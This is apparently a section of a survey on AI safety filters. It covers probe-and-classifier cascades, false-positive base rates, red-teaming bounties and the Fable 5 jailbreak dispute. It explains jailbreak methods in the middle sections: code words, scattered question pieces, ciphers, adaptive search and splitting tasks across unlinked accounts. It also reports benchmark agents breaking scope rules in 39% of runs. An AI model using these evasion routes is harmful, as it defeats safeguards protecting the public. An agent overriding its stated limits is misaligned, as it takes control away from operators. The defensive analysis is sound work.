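Suppose 15 tokens in a 16-token window score −2 and one scores 14. By itself, the high score would give a probability above 99.99%, but the average is (−30 + 14)/16 = −1, which gives only 27%. If all 16 tokens score 3, the average is also 3 and the probability is 95%. The averaged probe therefore responds to sustained signs of harm. In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

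The probe is also difficult to train because each label applies to a whole exchange. A conversation may begin with ordinary chemistry and become harmful only near the end, and standard training would penalize the probe for rating the opening as harmless. Anthropic instead weights the error at each token in proportion to e^(z̄ₜ), so the tokens with the highest scores count most. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, but it receives a large penalty for a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange.

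Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can control a model's output more easily than its activations. This is plausible, but a test on recorded jailbreaks cannot show whether it is true, because attackers can adapt to the probe once they face it.

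In the system built for production, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. The final score for those exchanges is

0.55 × (probe's raw score) + 0.45 × (classifier's raw score).

Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards have the same two stages. SC Media, citing the model's documentation, reported that a check on internal activations flags content and a classifier then makes the final decision. OpenAI's filter for GPT-5, released in 2025, also had two stages, but the first only determined whether the content was related to biology. Such a filter sends a student's biology homework to the second stage, which takes more compute, along with a question about biological weapons.

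### Refusals in production and the base rate

Anthropic ran the new system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, recording its verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of traffic. The company's paper compares four designs:

| Design | Computation, with separate classifiers as 100% | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
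| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final design needs about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

In the comparison above, the final design lowered the refusal rate by about a third, from 0.073% for Anthropic's rebuilt version of its 2025 design to 0.05%. Anthropic reports a larger fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the original 2025 system, which ran on a different model and different traffic. The final design also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier alone. The savings in computation are therefore much better established than the large drop in refusals.

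Even at this low rate, most alarms can be false. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 20 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 0.05% of the rest:

- True alarms: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- False alarms: 0.0005 × 999,980 ≈ 500

Only 19 of about 519 alarms, or 3.7%, are real. An operator who banned everyone the filter flagged would ban about 26 innocent people for each guilty one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.002%. To users, the filter looks very accurate because it interrupts only one harmless exchange in 2,000. But some users, such as chemists, will probably be interrupted far more often than others, such as people planning a holiday.

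### The threshold and the safety margin

The four categories of cybersecurity use that Anthropic published for Fable 5 show which requests fall into its safety margin, the probably harmless ones that it blocks on purpose:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, moving stolen data, tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defenses by breaking in, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until there are better controls on who has access |
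| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is a false positive |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign use. It also provides some protection against jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets slightly past the threshold will usually elicit content from the margin rather than dangerous content.

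The categories are hard to apply from text alone. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization, and a conversation seldom contains reliable evidence of either. The company deals with this partly by checking customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

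The boundary between high-risk and low-risk dual use also moves over time. Finding a software flaw is high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk otherwise. The correct verdict on the same request can therefore change when a competitor releases a better model, even if the classifier does not change.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas retraining can reduce both. Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026 by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, generating new training data from it and retraining. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from missing more of that research. Retraining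 can also increase wrongful blocks, as the classifier that Anthropic trained in June to block one reported bypass flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Fable 5.1, released in September, had a wider safety margin than Fable 5 but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company also changed its policy to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that reduction probably comes from the looser policy rather than a more accurate classifier. Fable 5.1 still scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards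 that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Refusing or handing over to a weaker model

When a filter flags a request, the system can refuse it or hand it to a less capable model. Anthropic said Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. A user whose harmless question was flagged still got a good answer, while an attacker was limited to what Opus 4.8 could provide. Because false positives are less disruptive when the user still gets an answer, the operator can set a larger safety margin. Anthropic set one large enough to send most biology and chemistry requests to the older model.

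Falling back to a weaker model is safe only if that model lacks the dangerous ability, and it does not suit requests that no model should answer. The weaker model may also be easier to attack. paddo notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

Anthropic also tried a third approach, weakening answers without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 did this for some requests outside cybersecurity and biology, and that the company expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse. Within days Anthropic apologized and replaced the hidden measure with a visible handover to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden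 one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. A visible handover lets honest users understand why the answer got worse, but it also immediately shows attackers which prompts the filter catches.

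## How content filters fail under jailbreaking

A content filter can fail because it lacks information that the model has, because the text is unlike its training examples, or because attackers use its decisions to improve their prompts. It can also fail even when it classifies every request correctly, if an attacker splits a harmful task into individually harmless requests.

### Missing context

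The first Constitutional Classifiers checked the prompt and the reply separately, while the model read the whole conversation. Anthropic found two kinds of attack that exploited this difference. In one, the user has the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. In the other, called a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and the model puts them together. The input classifier misses the question because it never appears whole in the prompt.

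An exchange classifier is harder to fool in these ways, partly because the model's answer often brings the scattered pieces together. But a filter is usually a smaller model than the one it guards, so it may miss content written in a cipher that only the larger model can decode.

Such disguises also confuse the model, but some do so much less than others. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, with and without two attacks of this kind. Its accuracy was 74.2% on the plain questions, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, but the second removed only about half, and an attacker can choose the second.

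Later tests cast much more doubt on the argument that jailbreaks degrade a model's answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its longest reasoning setting. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, some of which larger models could read but Haiku 4.5 could not.

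Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that take several steps of reasoning than on questions of recall. In a preliminary test on an agent task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%, so multiple-choice questions may understate the loss on long practical work. However, the loss shrinks as models improve, and Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe to release.

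### Unfamiliar text

A trained classifier is most reliable on text that resembles its training examples, and attackers can write text unlike those examples. Some early jailbreak filters blocked prompts that a language model rated as very improbable. This caught attacks that add a string of gibberish to a request but, according to Wang and colleagues, only those attacks. Wang and colleagues, who benchmarked guardrails in 2025, also described a "general lack of universality", meaning that many guardrails suited only certain models or certain kinds of attack. In *SelfGrader* (April 2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues still listed limited robustness to unseen attacks among the weaknesses of existing guardrails.

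*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen open guard models (language models that classify text as safe or unsafe) on clean text and two sets of altered text. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Guard model | Harmful text missed: clean | Altered, set 1 | Altered, set 2 | Harmless text blocked: clean | Altered, set 1 | Altered, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion parameters | 10% | 21% | 43% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
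| SingGuard, 2 billion | 12% | 24% | 28% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Shieldstral, 3 billion | 13% | 24% | 34% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6 billion | 5% | 13% | 16% | 2% | 13% | 3% |

All four filters missed more harmful text when it was altered. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which the researchers built themselves, missed the least, but it blocked 13% of the harmless text in one altered set. A filter that treats disguise as a sign of harm will also block some harmless text that is oddly written.

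Other comparisons from 2026 show how much error rates depend on the test. *TRACE* (2026) reports that some of the 18 guard models it compared blocked large amounts of safe content, and that prompts in simple encodings remained hard to detect. On the harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), by contrast, the false positive rate was 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. An operator choosing a filter should therefore not combine a false positive rate from one test with a miss rate from another.

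Tests of whole systems measure the model's own refusals and any filter together. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. Three systems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe responses to the attack prompts than to the plain requests. A clumsy jailbreak can make a request look more suspicious or confuse the model so much that its answer is useless.

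### Attackers who learn from refusals

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far worse against an attacker that adapts. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a program that changes its disguise after each failure. Its success rate was nearly 100% against both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and YuFeng-XGuard, the filter that had missed between 10% and 43% of harmful text in the comparison above.

The researchers then trained a new guard on the program's attacks. They included harmless prompts in the same disguises so that the guard would learn to detect harmful intent instead of odd formatting. It caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks and passed nearly all the harmless ones on standard tests. This is good evidence for retraining, but the benchmarks don't measure how well the guard would withstand new attacks adapted to it.

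Anthropic has tested its classifiers against attackers who adapt through red-teaming, in which a developer invites testers to attack its system. It offered up to $35,000 for a single technique that made the guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic called a technique a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

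| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Techniques that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The count of zero universal jailbreaks for the cascade covers only the reward program. Anthropic says in a footnote that expert testers outside the program did find some, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

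The counts are too small to rank the newer designs. If the final system were exactly as weak as the cascade, and each query had the same independent chance of success, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 48% of the time. There is better evidence that the three newer designs together improve on the oldest one, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000. For the last two systems, Anthropic also gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier to find.

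Anthropic here calls a technique "universal" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain, and the final system's one high-risk vulnerability seems to meet that definition.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack cost about $330 and used about 660,000 queries, but it took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

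That attack also reduces the quality of the model's answers only slightly. Zhu and colleagues tried it on 25 harmful biology prompts, and it got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier on 92% to 100% of them, depending on the model. The models' scores on the science questions fell by less than 5%. Some complex ciphers evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but lowered scores by about a third. Capability loss therefore hinders attackers who depend on ciphers much more than those with a strong automated method.

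*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared kinds of attack on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that tries many prompts and develops the most promising | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
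| Repeated rewriting after refusals (partial runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Fixed disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two models tested with them. Attacks that adapt to refusals worked on about 5% to 9% of requests. Much of Fable 5's advantage against search attacks came from how often it returned nothing. Across search and persuasion attacks combined, it replied to 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. When the models replied, search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. An operator can still count an empty reply as a successful defense, whether it came from a filter or from the model.

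The rates reflect the models more than their filters, because Franco did not model the output filters and monitoring of a production system. The study used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may explain part of the apparent decline from Fable 5. On cybersecurity requests, search succeeded 11.4% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.6% against Fable 5 and 1.1% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so an attacker caught by the filter then faces a model that is less capable but easier to jailbreak.

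Another reply to these results is that a filter can protect people by making attacks difficult, even if it cannot stop them all. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a strategy of making universal jailbreaks very difficult to produce and using monitoring to catch those that succeed. The red-teaming supports this up to a point, since tens of hours of skilled work will deter most casual users. However, an organized group could do that work, and most of it falls on whoever develops the attack first. Reproducing UK AISI's attack took a researcher at a leading company several weeks, even with the institute's help, but anyone who obtained the finished jailbreak could use it with little effort until the developer blocked it.

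The effort a jailbreak takes also depends on the rest of the system. Thousands of blocked prompts would probably get an ordinary account banned, so the attacker's main difficulty may be getting new accounts. A jailbreak can take very little effort when the attacker mainly has to overcome trained refusals. Franco's search program needed no human expert, and about half of its apparent successes against Fable 5 came at the first step.

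### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

New accounts also help an attacker who splits up a task. Suppose a forbidden program has four parts, each of which programmers routinely request for legitimate work. The attacker can request each part from a different account and combine the answers on his own computer. Each request is harmless on its own, so a filter that checks requests separately would not catch the attack even if it were more accurate.

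In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on 91 tasks that language models refuse when asked directly. The tasks needed 365 separate pieces of functionality, about four per task. The researchers also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They considered a defense acceptable only if it blocked at most 1% of these requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

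If a filter can block only about 1% of harmless requests and cannot tell the attacker's requests from them, it can block only about 1% of the attacker's requests too. An attack split into four requests then gets through in full with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%, and the attacker can retry any request that fails.

Besides checking the text of a request, a defense can link requests from one account, compare them with earlier traffic and block the one that would complete a harmful set. This works if the service knows which requests belong together. But if four accounts each ask for one part of such a set, they could belong to one attacker or to four strangers, and the service's records may look the same in both cases. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on what any defense can do with such records.

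In their experiments, all ten defenses either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On types of task that were new to the defenses, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded within two. Attackers also benefited from learning what the service allowed and blocked. An attacker who used only that record succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted.

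The researchers chose only tasks that an attacker can split into innocent parts, so the results don't show how many dangerous tasks can be split this way. They counted an attack as successful once the service had released every necessary answer, whether or not the assembled program worked. The study also assumes that the attacker can obtain accounts that the service cannot link to each other. Reliable identity checks, or a cost for each new account, would remove much of this advantage, but would make the service less private and less convenient for everyone else.

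### The Fable 5 episode

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was about how much harm a narrow jailbreak could do. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found the bypass within days of the model's release on June 9 and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call about another subject, then described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

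The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

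Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to CNAS, the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing Politico, says officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns. A senior White House official, quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

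The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export limits. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the administration also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which a few minor, already known vulnerabilities were found. It argued that if withdrawing a model over such a finding became the general standard, no developer could release new models.

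After more testing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code in Amazon's report. If these results are right, the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new. The results do not show whether the same technique would have exposed more serious flaws in other software, which matters more for national security. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos.

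The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had worked with officials on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the model may give information in the remaining cases, but not enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

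The 99% figure applies to one known technique. It is a good measure of whether Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but a poor guide to how the filter would perform against someone who adapts the technique. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer can currently supply. As CNAS notes, the British institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute also jailbroke Fable 5 in single-turn conversations within hours and extended the attack to longer agent tasks within days.

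### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The episode showed that developers and governments had no shared way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. An assessor adds up scores on four axes: capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponization (for someone who already knows the technique) and discoverability.

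If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it.

The first axis, capability gain, compares the model with existing tools, so the score for the same output can change over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw then, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain would be zero.

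If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak would probably rate CJS-0 on this scale, because weaker models could do the same things. The government's view that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities implies a capability gain above zero, so the other three axes would also count. The scale makes the disagreement more precise, but someone still has to measure the capability gain, and a developer has a commercial interest in a low score for its own model.

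CNAS proposes that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, run a standing process for such assessments. Its four axes are how widely the jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked material is, how many people can obtain or reproduce it, and whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agent task. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for the type of interaction. Such an axis would matter for an attack like the British institute's on Fable 5, which began with single exchanges and reached agent tasks only after days of more work.

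## Restricting scope by instruction, training and topic classifiers

A content filter has to recognize harm in whatever form a user presents it. An airline's booking assistant can refuse most harmful requests simply because they have nothing to do with bookings. A developer can instruct the model to judge whether each request is within scope, train it further to do so, or use a separate classifier. Only the classifier is a guardrail in the strict sense, but all three methods depend on learned judgment, which a clever prompt may mislead.

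### Teaching a model its scope

In 2024, Yunis and colleagues at IBM Research defined "scoping" a language model as making it answer permitted requests as well as before and refuse all others, including kinds that never came up in training. They tested three small open models, Mistral 7B, Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the requests came from a public collection of tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, summarizing news and continuing a dialogue. A typical experiment used 2,048 permitted requests and as many irrelevant ones.

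The simplest method was to instruct the model in a system prompt to answer only requests about the permitted task and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. The other methods also used this prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model to answer permitted requests correctly and to reply to irrelevant ones with the refusal sentence. In direct preference optimization, they gave the model both replies to each request and trained it to prefer the right one. They also tried a probe, a small neural network that used the model's activations to classify each request as acceptable or not, without changing the model itself.

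Circuit Breakers, a method that other researchers had designed to stop dangerous answers, disrupt the activations behind unwanted outputs. Let r(x) be the activations that request x produces at certain layers of the original model, and r′(x) the activations it produces in the model under training. Training reduces a weighted sum of two penalties:

- for a permitted request: ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖²
- for an irrelevant request: max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x)))

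The penalty for a permitted request is the squared distance between the old and new activations, so training keeps them close. The penalty for an irrelevant request is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the old activations were (1, 0), new activations of (0.6, 0.8) would give a penalty of 0.6, and (0, 1) would give a penalty of 0. Once the activations have turned this far, the model can no longer produce a sensible answer. When a model restricted to judging sentiment was asked to write a letter, it repeated "words" and "TV". A developer would have to catch such output and show the customer a proper refusal.

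### The value of varied examples

The table gives average refusal rates for Mistral 7B in two experiments. In one, the permitted requests were six kinds of language task, and the irrelevant training examples were math problems and program execution. The other swapped the two groups. The "new kinds" are question answering and general requests such as recipes, which were in neither group.

| Method | Language tasks permitted: permitted requests refused | New kinds refused | Math and programs permitted: permitted requests refused | New kinds refused |
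|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference optimization | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Every method that involved training refused at least 95% of irrelevant requests of the kinds used in training. The system prompt alone refused 70% in one experiment and 33% in the other. New kinds of request are a harder and more realistic test, because no developer can collect examples of everything a user might ask.

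A model fine-tuned on two kinds of irrelevant request refused 28% of requests of new kinds, and one fine-tuned on six kinds refused 52%. The permitted tasks also differed, which confounds the comparison, but fine-tuning again improved greatly when Yunis and colleagues kept the permitted task fixed and added more kinds of irrelevant example. Circuit Breakers did relatively well when there was little variety. The number of examples mattered much less, and most methods worked with as few as 128. Variety probably matters because a model trained to refuse only math learns to allow everything else, and it needs varied examples to learn to refuse everything outside its job.

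Circuit Breakers wrongly refused as many permitted requests as the system prompt did, because the method preserves the original model's behavior on permitted tasks, including its mistakes. Small changes in the length of training also changed the results sharply. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning or a probe, except when varied examples are hard to get.

They then attacked Mistral 7B in seven ways, editing only the user's message. The attacks included a false system prompt, an opening exchange about a permitted task, encoded text, and an automated search that kept rewriting the request. The system prompt and fine-tuning did poorly. Circuit Breakers and the probe resisted the attacks best, although the probe also often refused permitted requests. The researchers concluded that none of the methods was "even close to perfect". Encoded text got past all of them, but the replies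 were mostly generic greetings or invalid code, so an attacker would have gained little.

Circuit Breakers are more robust, possibly because they changed the model's activations throughout the prompt, while fine-tuning and preference optimization changed them mainly near the end. The other methods may therefore leave more of the original behavior accessible to an attacker, though the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

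### Later tests of instructions

Delcourt, Baek and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Scoping LLMs* (2025), using the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The models were supposed to answer multiple-choice questions on science, technology, engineering and math (STEM) and refuse questions on other subjects. Instructions either changed little or reduced accuracy on all subjects, even when the model first had to classify the question. Fine-tuning reduced the smaller model's accuracy by more than 5% on other subjects and by less than 1% on STEM.

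Simple classifiers that read the model's activations did much better, cutting accuracy on other subjects to 5% or less. But STEM accuracy also fell, by 6.5% for the larger model and 18% for the smaller one. The researchers trained and tested the classifiers on questions from the same collection and did not test any attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle unfamiliar or disguised requests.

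Larger models follow a scope instruction much better, at least when users don't disguise off-topic requests. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested each model as 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each assistant had a system prompt describing its role, what it should and should not do, how to resist manipulation and what to say when refusing. The off-topic requests were 3,351 factual exam questions. Another model then rewrote each question to look like part of the assistant's job while keeping its content. For example, a bank's assistant might receive a physics question framed as a banking matter. The table shows results in English.

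| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Qwen-3 was almost perfect on plain questions but answered most of the disguised ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused nearly all the disguised questions, so instructions do not inherently have this weakness. However, the test was mild because the model that rewrote the questions did not learn from refusals. Lei and colleagues call the disguised questions "adaptive" because each fits a particular assistant. With a further change to the prompt, they got out-of-scope coding help from ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

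Reminding Llama 3.3 after the user's message to go back to its system prompt raised its refusal rate for disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4% and barely affected on-topic ones. The same reminder made Gemma-3 27B reject most on-topic questions, so a developer would have to test this fix on each model.

One successful attack can also make the next one easier. Lei and colleagues found that after a human resources assistant running on Llama 3.3 answered one disguised question, its refusal rate on plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. A separate classifier that judges each message alone would not have this weakness, because its input would not include the earlier answer.

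Instructions can also fail without an attack. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a stated rule. In one, the agent had to check whether an ordinary helpdesk user could read a restricted ticket, and was instructed to avoid changing who owned any ticket. The only way to read the ticket was to reassign it. A well-behaved agent would try the permitted routes, fail and stop.

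The agents broke the rules in 558 of 1,440 runs, or 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed them in 34.4% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable model tested, did so in 70.0%. Trinity Large Thinking had the highest compliance rate, 86.7%, but it completed only 12.2% of the tasks even without rules, so it had less opportunity to break them. Rewriting the rules as a formal brief, with headings for what was in and out of scope, did not reliably improve compliance.

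These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, where an agent can usually reach its goal by permitted means. The count is also uncertain, because a judge model identified 331 of the violations, and a human expert who audited 50 such verdicts agreed with only 36. The other 227 violations are practically certain, because the agent submitted a code that it could get only by breaking the rule.

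### Classifiers with lists of functions

*Persona Guardrail* (October 2026) describes a separate classifier that Uber uses to check its customer-facing agents. For each agent, the company keeps plain-language lists of allowed and forbidden functions. A language model drafts the allowed list from the agent's code, tools and system prompt. The guardrail then runs on real traffic without blocking anything, so that developers can see which legitimate requests the draft missed. In operation, the classifier reads the lists and one message, from either the user or the agent, and returns "allow" or "block".

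Uber tested different versions of the lists on messages to and from four imaginary assistants, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. The hardest off-topic messages would have suited another of the assistants, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant.

| What the classifier receives | Attacks blocked | Off-topic messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
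| Allowed list | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowed list, revised after studying errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Forbidden list | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The forbidden list caught most attacks but missed most off-topic messages, because nobody can write down everything a bank's assistant should not discuss. Adding it to the revised allowed list caught more of both but more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked.

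The test favors the allowed list because Uber labeled the messages according to the same list it gave the classifier. The results therefore measure how well the classifier applies a list, not whether the list is right. The attacks came from fixed templates, and none adapted to refusals or extended over several turns. Uber reports that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of messages and wrongly allows less than 2%.

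Speed also limited the choice of classifier. Uber wanted a decision within 100 milliseconds and chose a model with a median time of 95 milliseconds. That model let through 15% of a general set of attacks. A related model let through only 7% but took 150 milliseconds. The chosen model also accepted slightly more legitimate requests, which mattered because Uber has many ordinary customers.

Uber's classifier blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. Blocking the whole message is sensible when a hotel booking request also contains an instruction to steal data, but a customer who adds an innocent off-topic question to a booking request will usually get no help with either.

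### Fable 5's biology block

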